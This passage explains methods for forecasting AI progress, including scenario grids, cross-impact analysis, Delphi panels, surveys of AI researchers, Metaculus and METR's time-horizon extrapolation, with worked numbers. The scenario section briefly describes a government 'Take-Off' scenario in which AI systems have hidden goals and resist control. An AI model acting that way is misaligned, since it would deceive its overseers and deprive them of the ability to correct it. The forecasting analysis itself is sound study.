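Panels also make the error that Ritchey calls over-constraining, which is ruling out a pair because of an indirect link that another judgement already covers. For example, a panel might declare faster progress impossible under the international cap only because the cap limits computing power, which the third judgement already covers. Ruling out this pair as well would remove 16 more combinations, all in which progress speeds up through better algorithms or AI-run research, which the cap doesn't restrict.

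### How time enters

The pair check doesn't show when a combination could occur, because the panel judges only whether two states can exist together. Most studies of AI therefore assess which states are possible by a fixed year, often 2030. A panel can also make speed one of the dimensions, as in the invented grid, so that each combination implies an earlier or later date.

A forecaster can then use the combinations to estimate when a milestone will arrive. For the bookkeeping milestone, suppose the forecaster sorts the 168 combinations into three groups by speed of progress and estimates the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 for each. The estimates are 80% if progress is faster, 46% if it is unchanged and 15% if it is slower, so the overall forecast must lie between 15% and 80%. To get a single number, the forecaster must also estimate how likely each group is. If those chances are 30%,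 50% and 20%, respectively, the overall probability is 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.46 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.50. The forecaster gets the three groups from the grid, but must get all six probabilities from their own judgement or another method.

### Scenarios for AI in 2030 and after

People who write scenarios for governments have used the method more than people who forecast dates. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains the British government's current scenarios and explains how the office made an earlier set in 2023, which it published in April 2025. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* in July 2025. Kyle Kilian, who studies AI risk, designed a much larger grid. The OECD published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* by Hobbs and colleagues in February 2026.

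| Project | Dimensions | Possible combinations | How the authors narrowed them | Type of method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2023 set | 5, with two extremes each | 32 | Pair check to 13, then a vote for 5 | Morphological analysis with workshops |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 revision | 6, each scored from 1 to 5 | 15,625 | Rewrote the earlier scenarios and replaced one | Scenario writing on the earlier framework |
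| Centre for Future Generations | 9 yes-or-no conditions | 512 | Ruled out pairs and triplets, then grouped the rest | Morphological analysis, then judgement |
| Kilian, early version | 14, with three or four conditions each | About 15 million | Planned a pair check and grouping by computer | Morphological analysis with ratings |
| OECD | 1, the pace of progress | 4 | No pairs to check | Simple scenarios |

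The Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts for its 2023 set of scenarios. It chose five uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics) and tested each extreme outcome against every other. The experts then voted for the five of 13 scenarios they found most diverse and informative, so the choice didn't depend on likelihood.

The office says it used the same methodology for the June 2026 revision. It describes new evidence, expert workshops and peer review, but does not describe eliminating pairs again. Checking every pair of scores on different dimensions would have required 375 judgements, because there are six dimensions, each scored from 1 to 5. The office instead explains in writing how the dimensions affect one another, for example that faster progress tends to outpace safety measures.

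Its main structural change was to separate labour displacement from adoption, because the old dimension mixed up how widely people use AI with what it does to jobs. The office raised the adoption score from 3 in the old scenario, "AI Disrupts the Workforce", to 5 in the new version, "Transformation Economy", reasoning that AI can't displace workers widely unless many firms adopt it. A pair check in 2023 could not have found this inconsistency, because the two states belonged to the same dimension.

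The office also rescored the old scenarios to reflect events since 2023. "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn", and even the lowest capability score now stands for systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. "AI Wild West" became "Open Frontier" and fell from 3 to 1 on capability because it now describes a slowdown. The office merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "AI on a Knife Edge" into "Take-Off", in which AI systems have hidden goals and resist control. It added "Augmented Growth", a more hopeful scenario in which people stay involved in most work.

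Some of these scenarios contain dates. In "Slow Burn" progress slows after 2028, and in "Take-Off" the leading systems outperform experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029. These dates were chosen to fit the stories, and the office says that estimating each scenario's likelihood was outside the scope of its work.

The Centre for Future Generations published more of its reasoning about exclusions. Its nine conditions include whether AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster, whether one developer leads by a year, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed to restrict development. It ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated research, because it thought governments would not treat AI as a security priority without the rapid gains that automation would bring.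 It also ruled out one combination of three conditions, in which a developer is a year ahead, the United States has a narrow lead over China, and there is no international agreement. Checking only pairs of conditions would have missed this conflict, because any two of the three can occur together.

The four exclusions that the Centre describes reduce the 512 combinations to 210. The Centre grouped these into about ten storylines, then revised them after feedback from 20 experts into five scenarios, several of which have alternative endings. The scenarios are a plateau, dominance by big companies, diplomacy, an arms race and a take-off. Most of the narrowing therefore came from grouping similar futures and choosing those most relevant to policy. One exclusion, which removed futures with powerful downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, was unrelated to consistency. The Centre did not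 consider these futures unlikely, but left them out because misuse mattered more for policy and it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

The Centre wrote each scenario year by year and added figures, including scores on RE-Bench, the set of research-engineering tasks that Lifland and Jurkovic started from. From a score of 0.75 in 2024, it assumed gains of about 0.05 to 0.1 a year in its slower scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in its faster ones. The score would reach 1.5 in 2027 at a steady 0.25 a year, but not until 2039 at 0.05 a year. Lifland and Jurkovic counted 1.5 as saturation on a slightly smaller set of tasks. The comparison shows how much the date depends on the pace of progress, but the Centre chose the rates to illustrate its scenarios, so they are not evidence about which date is right.

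Kilian's grid was far larger. In an early version, he asked people to rate how plausible each condition was and how much it would raise or lower the risk from AI. He planned to use a computer to group similar combinations. But people rated each condition separately, so two conditions could both get high ratings even if they couldn't occur together. Kilian still needed the pair check, which would have taken roughly 1,000 judgements.

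### The choice of dimensions

A future can't appear in the grid unless the grid includes the dimension that distinguishes it. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 candidate dimensions and kept the nine it considered most causally independent. It set aside a global economic crisis, a shortage of chips and a shortage of training data because they act mainly through other conditions, such as whether anyone automates AI research. That is reasonable for policy scenarios, but someone forecasting a date would want those conditions included, since they affect how soon automated research arrives. The Centre also left out job losses because it considered them a consequence of other conditions, while the Government Office for Science gave them their own dimension.

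Ritchey's partial answer is that checking pairs quickly exposes poorly defined concepts, because a panel has to define every state and compare it with all the states in the other rows. Critics can also inspect the grid and add a missing dimension. But the check doesn't catch every unclear definition. In its list of conditions, the Centre defines a narrow American lead as less than a year, but when explaining why it excluded the triplet, it describes the same condition as a lead of at least a year.

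Some modellers also object that dimensions often overlap. Ritchey replies that in policy work the contradictions between overlapping dimensions are worth finding, because they show where people's positions conflict. That was true of the Swedish shelters, where one dimension came from a feasibility study and the other from a government programme. Overlap is less useful to forecasters, because it leads to double counting once they assign probabilities, as shared causes do in an objective tree.

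### Consistency and likelihood

A combination that passes every check may still be very improbable. The share of surviving combinations that include a given state doesn't measure that state's probability, even roughly, because the share depends on how finely the panel divides the states. In the invented grid, progress is faster in 64 of the 168 combinations, or 38%. If the panel splits "faster" into "somewhat faster" and "much faster", and both are subject to the same exclusions, the two states together account for 128 of 232 combinations, or 55%, although nobody's view of AI has changed.

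The scenario writers say they aren't trying to predict. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously and discuss what might lead to it. The Government Office for Science wants departments to test whether a policy would hold up in all five futures. Scenarios without likelihoods may be enough for judging a policy that costs little or works in every scenario. But a department with the resources to prepare for only two of the five still needs to know which are more likely.

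In its key findings, the Government Office for Science expects a few companies to continue to dominate the most advanced AI up to 2030. In "Open Frontier", many companies and countries compete at the front, so the office probably considers this scenario less likely than not. However, a reader can't turn the five scenarios into a probability distribution, because the office says that they aren't mutually exclusive and that the real future will contain elements of each. Anyone who wants a distribution has to assign probabilities to the combinations in the grid, which are mutually exclusive.

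### Adding probabilities with cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1960s, is one way to do this. Experts give each event a probability, then say how that probability would change if each of the other events happened. A computer simulates the period many times. In each run, it randomly draws whether each event happens and adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events after every draw. The share of runs in which a milestone arrives by a given year is its estimated probability.

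Cross-impact analysis requires much more from the experts than a consistency check. For the invented grid, a consistency check needs 90 answers, one for whether each pair of states can coexist. Cross-impact analysis needs 180 conditional probabilities, two for each pair, because the chance of faster progress given AI-run research differs from the chance of AI-run research given faster progress. It also needs a probability for each of the 15 states.

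The answers also have to be consistent with one another. Suppose an expert puts the chance of faster progress at 40%, the chance of AI-run research at 30%, and the chance of faster progress given AI-run research at 90%. The chance of both is then 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%, so the chance of AI-run research given faster progress must be 0.27 / 0.4 = 67.5%. An expert asked for that last figure separately might easily say 50%, and the analyst would then have to adjust the answers or ask the expert to revise them.

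Even coherent answers about every pair don't determine the probability of each combination. The probabilities of the 243 combinations must add up to 100%, so specifying them takes 242 independent numbers. The probabilities of the single states and of all the pairs supply only 50. The rest depend on how three or more conditions interact, which an analyst must either ask about or assume. Ruling out a pair helps a little, because every combination that contains it then has zero probability.

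The work grows quickly with the number of events, since 100 events have 9,900 conditional probabilities between them. *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2019) mentions INTERAX, a commercial system that relied on a continuing Delphi study, a form of repeated anonymous questionnaire. Nearly 500 experts took part and maintained a database of about 100 possible events and 50 trends.

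### Maps of technologies with dates

Gruetzemacher thought that AI forecasts should not consist of dates alone, and that ordinary scenario planning could not handle the many routes to transformative AI, meaning AI that dramatically reshapes society. He used the term "scenario mapping" for several techniques that represent many possible developments as points, joined by arrows that show what leads to what. One of them, scenario network mapping, typically starts with several hundred possibilities from expert workshops and reduces them to between 30 and 50, but it does not produce probabilities.

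His own proposal, judgmental distillation mapping, was meant to supply them. The points on the map are technologies. Groups of forecasters give a probability for each date for the technologies near enough to forecast directly. Experts judge how these lead to later technologies that nobody can forecast directly, and a simulation calculates the later dates. For the bookkeeping milestone, the inputs might be software that retains a year of a firm's records and software that asks staff for missing facts, and the milestone might follow a year after both exist. If one run of the simulation draws 2028 and 2030 for the inputs, the milestone arrives in 2031. Thousands of runs produce a full probability curve for the milestone's date.

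This map is closer to an objective tree with dates than to a morphological grid, and it has the same difficulty as the tree with inputs that depend on a common cause. It covers only technology. Gruetzemacher left economic and political conditions to separate, later scenario exercises, although he suggested that a second round of mapping could include them. Without that second round, regulation and rivalry between states, which are prominent in the British and Brussels scenarios, would still have no probabilities.

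In Gruetzemacher's comparison of four mapping techniques, judgmental distillation mapping is the one suited to complex cases that require probabilities, and its maps contain 6 to 30 scenarios. He lists its cost and its need for a diverse group of experts as weaknesses. The person running the process must also use a good deal of judgement to combine the experts' views into one map. The example map in the 2019 paper used randomly assigned dates to show what a result might look like. Gruetzemacher later developed and demonstrated two mapping techniques in his thesis, *Forecasting Transformative AI*. In 2020 he and colleagues still found little public work that mapped AI's possible paths, and they invited others to try variations on his framework or combine publication data with expert adjustment.

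## Expert panels, surveys and forecasting platforms

The dates in objective trees and morphological grids usually come from a group of experts. Forecasters can also skip the diagram and ask the group directly when a milestone will arrive. They might question a small panel several times, survey thousands of researchers once, or keep a question open on a website where people can revise their forecasts at any time.

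### A Delphi study round by round

In the Delphi method, a group answers an anonymous questionnaire over several rounds, and the organisers share the members' answers with the group between rounds. Dayé (2018) traces the method to the early 1950s, when logicians and mathematicians at RAND ran experiments on how well groups of experts could predict.

The 1964 RAND study that asked for breakthroughs both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years used the Delphi method. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) report approaching about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. The study had six panels, including one on scientific breakthroughs and one on automation. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart, with an average of 14 or 15 replies per round. Panel members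 did not debate face to face, so nobody could sway the others through seniority or eloquence.

In the first round, the science panel listed the breakthroughs it expected, and the organisers merged the replies into 49 items. In the second, each member divided the probability of each item among periods running past 2013. For each item, the organisers found the year by which each member's cumulative probability reached 50%. They then took the median and the two quartiles of those years. The quartiles mark off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers.

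They judged that the panel broadly agreed on ten items, and announced this in the third round so that anyone who disagreed could object. They chose 17 of the other 39 for further questions, reworded some of them, and asked members whose dates fell outside the majority's range to explain why. In the fourth round they circulated the minority's reasons and the majority's view, and asked for dates again.

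One item was the widespread, socially accepted use of drugs to change personality. The panel's median forecast moved from 2050 to 2000, and then to 1983 in the last round, even though the panel had by then read the minority's argument that research on such drugs had barely begun and that public hostility would cause delays.

In four of the panels, the range between the quartiles typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width. Gordon and Helmer warn against reading too much into this, because people had joined and left the panels between rounds and some questions had changed. They also describe the feedback as a mild form of anonymous social pressure, and admit that they should have pressed harder for the minority's reasons.

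The automation panel's forecasts for machine intelligence depended heavily on how the question was worded. The first version was about computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, and the upper quartile was "never". The organisers replaced this with a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer was then 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. After they explained that "comprehends" meant only being able to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams, the median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000. The panel may not have become more optimistic about computers, since it was answering a clearer and probably easier question.

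The weapons panel also gave separate dates for normal development and for a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, members expected a crash programme to at least halve the wait. When the organisers asked for a single date that allowed for either possibility, the answers typically varied more, because each member also had to guess what governments would do.

### What became of the 1964 dates

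Gordon and Helmer gave exact medians for some of the automation forecasts and listed the rest in order of date, so readers can place those within a few years.

| Forecast by the automation panel | Median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Direct links from shops to banks to check credit | Between 1974 and 1979 | Roughly right; electronic checks began in the 1970s and spread in the 1980s |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | Between 1974 and 1979 | Decades late |
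| Office automation that displaces a quarter of the workforce | Between 1974 and 1979 | Nothing on this scale had happened by 1979 |
| Widespread automatic decision-making in industrial and national planning | 1979 | Too vague to judge |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | No machine could do this in 1990 or 2000 |
| International agreements that use the output of automation to guarantee minimum living standards | 2024 | No such agreement exists |

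The IQ forecast is the closest to a modern AI milestone, and it was far too early. Software that could answer a wide range of printed questions with diagrams arrived only in the 2020s, after the forecast's upper quartile of 2000. The upper quartile had been 2025 in an earlier round, so the narrowing between rounds made this forecast worse.

The study looks more accurate if its dates are ignored. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a short RAND retrospective, lists automated translation among the many predictions that came true. But if a translation program arrives decades late, the forecast has failed anyone who planned around the original date.

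Unlike some of the other panels, the population panel underestimated the pace of change. It expected much slower growth than past trends suggested, and its median implied about 8 billion people in 2100. Bauman points out that the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020. The experts had good data and a reason to expect slower growth, the spread of birth control, but they overestimated how much growth would slow.

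### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys AI researchers without feeding the answers back to them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The survey's main milestone is high-level machine intelligence, which exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption.

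Survey organisers ask each respondent for three points on a probability curve, because drawing the whole curve would be a lot to ask. Some respondents estimate how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others estimate the probability that the milestone will arrive within three fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. In *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues explain how to combine the answers. They ran a similar survey in 2019, with 296 usable responses.

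The first step is to fit a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. This distribution is skewed, starts at zero and has two parameters, shape and scale. The fit uses the shape and scale that minimise the squared differences between the curve and the answers.

Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 17 and 90% within 39. A gamma distribution with a shape of 2 and a scale of 10 years fits these answers well. Its probability of arrival within *t* years is 1 − (1 + *t*/10) × e^(−*t*/10), which is 9%, 51% and 90% at those three points. For a more sceptical researcher who answers 21, 67 and 156 years, a gamma distribution with the same shape and a scale of 40 years fits.

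The second step is to combine the curves. In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts averaged the respondents' probabilities for each year. Zhang and colleagues instead took the median shape and the median scale, and drew the curve with those two values. With two researchers, each median is the midpoint between their values, which gives a shape of 2 and a scale of 25 years.

| Years until the probability reaches | 10% | 50% | 90% |
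|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 5 | 17 | 39 |
| Second researcher | 21 | 67 | 156 |
| Average of the two curves | 8 | 31 | 120 |
| Curve with the median shape and scale | 13 | 42 | 97 |

After 31 years the first researcher's curve is at 82% and the second's is at 18%, so the average is 50%. The other method puts the 50% point eleven years later, using the same answers. In the 2019 survey the two methods happened to give almost the same 50% year, about 2060, but the averaged curve was flatter, as in the example.

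A gamma distribution also has to reach 100% eventually, so it can't represent a researcher's belief that the milestone may never arrive. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise caution about the far end of the curve.

### Shifts between surveys and shifts from wording

In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the 738 respondents gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2060. ChatGPT came out between that survey and the 2023 one, whose respondents gave a 50% chance of arrival by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027.

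A fall of 13 years in one year could mean that researchers had learnt a lot, or that their earlier answers had little basis. Several results suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right.

In the 2023 survey, the date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but the date for "full automation of labour", when machines could take over every occupation, was 2116. It is hard to see what would keep an occupation out of their reach for those 69 years. The gap more likely arises because people answer differently when they picture whole jobs instead of tasks than because full automation also requires economic deployment, as Sarma and colleagues suggest. The question was about when occupations would become automatable, which is a matter of capability. The 2022 survey also had a gap, with full automation in 2164.

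Forecasts also depend heavily on whether the organisers ask for years or probabilities. Zhang and colleagues found that people who were given probabilities and asked for years expected human-level AI 57% sooner than people who were given years and asked for probabilities. If the second group's 50% point were 40 years away, the first group's would be about 17. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of such framing at ten to fifteen years, which is about the size of the shift from 2060 to 2047. Framing probably doesn't explain that shift, because AI Impacts used both versions each time. But the published date combines two quite different sets of answers, so it would change if they were weighted differently.

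Respondents also seem to pay little attention to how demanding the milestone is. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is a much easier milestone than the one in the 2016 survey, which required machines to do every task. Yet the 50% year was 2060, compared with 2058 in 2016 when they analysed both surveys in the same way. Another possible explanation is that researchers had come to expect slower progress, which offset the effect of the easier definition. When Zhang and colleagues gave the harder definition to 49 people who had answered in 2016, the group's 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076. This fits the second explanation, but with so few people the change wasn't statistically significant.

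Forecasts of smaller milestones moved much more. The year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the 2019 survey. The group did not bring forward its date for human-level AI, though such a large change might be expected to shift that date at least a little. Researchers may think that writing novels has little to do with the hardest remaining tasks. They may also not have based their date for human-level AI on their forecasts of nearer milestones.

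Open Philanthropy suggested in 2016 that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive may tend to say 10 to 50 years, because a shorter estimate needs a clear path to the technology and a longer one feels overconfident. The 50% years from the 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023 surveys were 42, 41, 38 and 24 years away, all inside that range. This doesn't prove that the respondents were guessing, since well-informed people could give the same answers.

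Survey results also depend on who answers, so the forecast date could change even if no researcher's opinion did. About 20% of the researchers Zhang and colleagues contacted replied, and those who did were more likely to work in universities than those who did not. Respondents who took their first degrees in Asia expected human-level AI 49% sooner than those who studied in North America.

Researchers' forecasts of nearer milestones can still be useful. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that experts in the 2016 survey had forecast six milestones too early and six too late.

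### Standing panels and Metaculus

A standing panel answers new questions regularly and can return to old ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The milestone counts as reached when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

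The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does happen, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that the milestone doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying each probability by 0.8 includes that chance and gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The ordinary median then falls around 2057, if the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the 80% and the years are medians of separate answers and may not describe any one expert.

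Using the panel's own vote as the test avoids having to write a detailed examination for AGI, but respondents then have to predict what their colleagues will believe. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* raised a related problem with an earlier question, which asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match to reality. Someone certain that 60% would choose "slow" and 40% "moderate" would answer 60 and 40 despite having no doubt that "slow" would win, so those numbers aren't probabilities. The AGI question doesn't have this problem because it asks for a probability.

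The panel also includes members of the public, who expected slower progress than the experts did. The public's median forecast for AI completing software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% reliability, was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. But in an older survey of Americans, described in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the public expected high-level machine intelligence far sooner than researchers did, giving it a 50% chance by 2026.

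Metaculus keeps its questions open continuously. In July 2026, its median for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, about eighteen years before the expert panel's conditional median, but the two groups were forecasting different events. One of the Metaculus tests is assembling a complicated model car from instructions. The panel's definition requires no physical skill, but it covers every office profession and limits the cost. A system could pass all the Metaculus tests and still be worse than a good lawyer at most of a lawyer's work.

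According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus forecasts for the weaker and stronger definitions of AGI had gone from about fifty years away to about five by 2025. The median date for the stronger definition has since moved later, from July 2032 in the August 2025 forecast to October 2032 eleven months later. A median should move later anyway as time passes without a success, and in this case probably by more than three months, because users had put a 25% chance on arrival by November 2027. So users seem to have taken the year's news as bringing the milestone slightly closer.

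### What feedback, incentives and averaging add

Feedback is most useful when people know different things. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% for a milestone by 2030, and each sees a piece of evidence that raises the estimate to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who had both should multiply the odds, giving 49 to 9, or 84%. If both forecasters read the same chart, the right answer is still 70%. Averaging their forecasts gives 70% in either case. They have to exchange reasons to find out whether they are relying on the same evidence, which is why Gordon and Helmer wanted more of the minority's arguments and more criticism of those arguments.

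Forecasters' predictions don't always converge when they exchange reasons. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a forecasting tournament on long-term risks in which superforecasters and experts first forecast alone and then worked in teams, with prizes for well-argued explanations. Over the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' medians for the date of advanced AI fell by 38%, while the spread of the experts' rose by 35%. Neither change shows whether the forecasts became more accurate.

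Incentives encourage people to take care and to say what they believe. They work best when a question resolves soon enough for the organisers to score the answers. For distant questions, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. This discourages careless answers, but it gives little reward to forecasters who notice something the other group has missed.

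Averaging cancels out errors that differ from person to person. Suppose each forecaster's date is typically wrong by ten years. If the errors are independent, the average of 100 forecasters is typically wrong by only one year, because the error shrinks with the square root of their number. But if any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of *N* forecasters is typically wrong by 10 × √(0.5 + 0.5/*N*) years. That is 7.4 years for ten people and 7.1 for either 100 or 2,778. Adding more people never makes the average more accurate than that of two independent forecasters.

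Forecasts of advanced AI probably have strongly correlated errors, because researchers, superforecasters and Metaculus users see the same product releases, read the same test results and follow each other's predictions. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is stronger evidence because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, which they regard as independent methods. The agreement is some evidence for earlier dates, but weaker than it would be if each group had its own information.

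The 2026 panel is a small example of this limit. When the survey opened, the best AI system could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Most of the increase that the experts expected by December had already happened, and a larger panel without access to that result could not have known this.

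## Trend extrapolation: from past test results to a date

Forecasters who use trend extrapolation write down how they extend past trends, whereas members of an expert panel may do this in their heads. Other people can then check which measurements the forecasters used, change an assumption and see how much the predicted date moves.

The forecaster chooses a measure, transforms it so that its past values lie close to a straight line, and fits the line. The forecaster then extends the line to find when it reaches a chosen threshold, and states how wrong that date could be.

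### Choosing a transformation

The right transformation depends on whether the measure has a ceiling. A quantity without one, such as the number of transistors on a chip, often grows by a similar percentage each year, so its logarithm rises in a straight line. A percentage score can't pass 100, so forecasters use the logit, the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Suppose the best bookkeeping software got 80% of entries right at the end of 2024 and 95% at the end of 2026. A straight line through these percentages rises 7.5 points a year, reaching 99.9% in August 2027 and an impossible 102.5% by the end of that year. The odds of a correct entry rose from 4:1 to 19:1 over the same period, a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate, the software would reach 99.9% accuracy, or odds of 999:1, early in 2032.

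If an auditor would accept 99%, the date is early 2029 instead. Changing the threshold moves the date by three years here, and more test scores wouldn't help anyone decide which threshold to use.

### The formula for the crossing date

For a quantity that doubles at a steady rate, the date follows from a short formula. Call the current value H₀, today's date t₀ and the doubling time D. The value at a later date t is then

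H(t) = H₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/D).

Setting H(t) equal to the threshold and taking logarithms to base 2 gives the crossing date:

t* = t₀ + D × log₂(threshold / current value).

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. If the current value is half of what the forecaster thought, reaching the milestone takes one more doubling and the forecast date moves later by D. An error in D changes the time needed for every remaining doubling.

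*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with o1, an OpenAI model that could do tasks of about 39 minutes. Reaching tasks that take a month of work would require about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. Halving the 39 minutes would add 0.6 years to the wait, while doubling the 218 days would add 4.8 years.

### How METR measures a time horizon

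That 39 minutes is a time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Kwa and colleagues developed the measure at METR, and many AI forecasts that give a date are now based on it.

METR began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from seconds to 30 hours. One of the shortest is picking out the file most likely to contain a password. METR wrote 66 of these very short tasks to measure early models such as GPT-2, which could do almost nothing longer.

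Next, the researchers timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another eight, it counts as a four-hour task. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable times. Counting only successes probably makes the long tasks look shorter than they are, because people who were struggling often gave up.

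Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, with tools for writing and running code, and a program marked every attempt as a pass or a fail. On the research-engineering tasks in RE-Bench, a pass meant matching the average score that people reached in about eight hours.

For each AI system, METR fits a curve to the results. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

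When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other parameter, β, controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) also gives the horizon for any other success rate *p* as *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β), which for 80% is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). Here is the curve for an invented system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.86.

| Length of task for a person | Chance that the AI succeeds |
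|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% |
| 1 hour | 89% |
| 2.4 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 23% |
| 167 hours | 9% |

This system's 80% horizon is 2.4 hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 50% horizons were four to six times as long as their 80% horizons, and that both had almost the same doubling time. If the ratio is five, a forecaster who requires 80% reliability instead of 50% therefore has to add 2.3 doublings to the forecast.

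The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The fitted line shows the horizon doubling every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long an AI can work unattended, a misreading METR (2026) has tried to correct. AI systems usually finish faster than people do. The horizon is also closer to the time a newcomer would need than to the time an experienced employee would need. Outside contractors given a few problems from METR's own code took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR designs its test tasks to need little background knowledge, so the gap there should be smaller, but a "month" of work on this scale may still be much less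 than a month for someone who knows the project.

### From twelve hours to a work month

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and METR put its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. Kwa and colleagues chose a work month of 167 hours as their threshold, partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. The threshold is 13.9 times the horizon, or 3.8 doublings.

The date depends on how far back the forecaster goes to measure the doubling time. METR (2026) published three doubling times in January, after enlarging its set of tasks to 228.

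| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Time for 3.8 doublings | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 745 days | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 498 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 338 days | January 2027 |

These dates are illustrative. METR fitted all three rates before it corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, so the corrected doubling times would be somewhat longer. The figure for Opus 4.6 already includes the correction.

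The starting point is uncertain too. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, starting from 66 hours would put the one-month horizon at the end of July 2026, and starting from 5 hours would put it at the end of November 2027. This sixteen-month spread is slightly wider than the thirteen months between the earliest and latest dates in the table. Over only four doublings, an error in the starting value can matter as much as an error in the rate. Forecasters usually address this by starting from the fitted line instead of the latest model. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction.

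Kwa and colleagues' own forecast in 2025 was for the middle of 2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Every date in the table falls before that interval begins. The interval covered only noise in the tasks, the runs and the choice of models. They said that most of their uncertainty came from the possibility that the trend would change or would not carry over to real work.

METR published newer measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites press reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about a work week and that the doubling time is 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, a one-month horizon is 2.1 doublings away and would arrive around April 2027, counting from Astra's release in September 2026. Both inputs are rounded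 and second-hand, but the result is within the range in the table.

### Test tasks and real work

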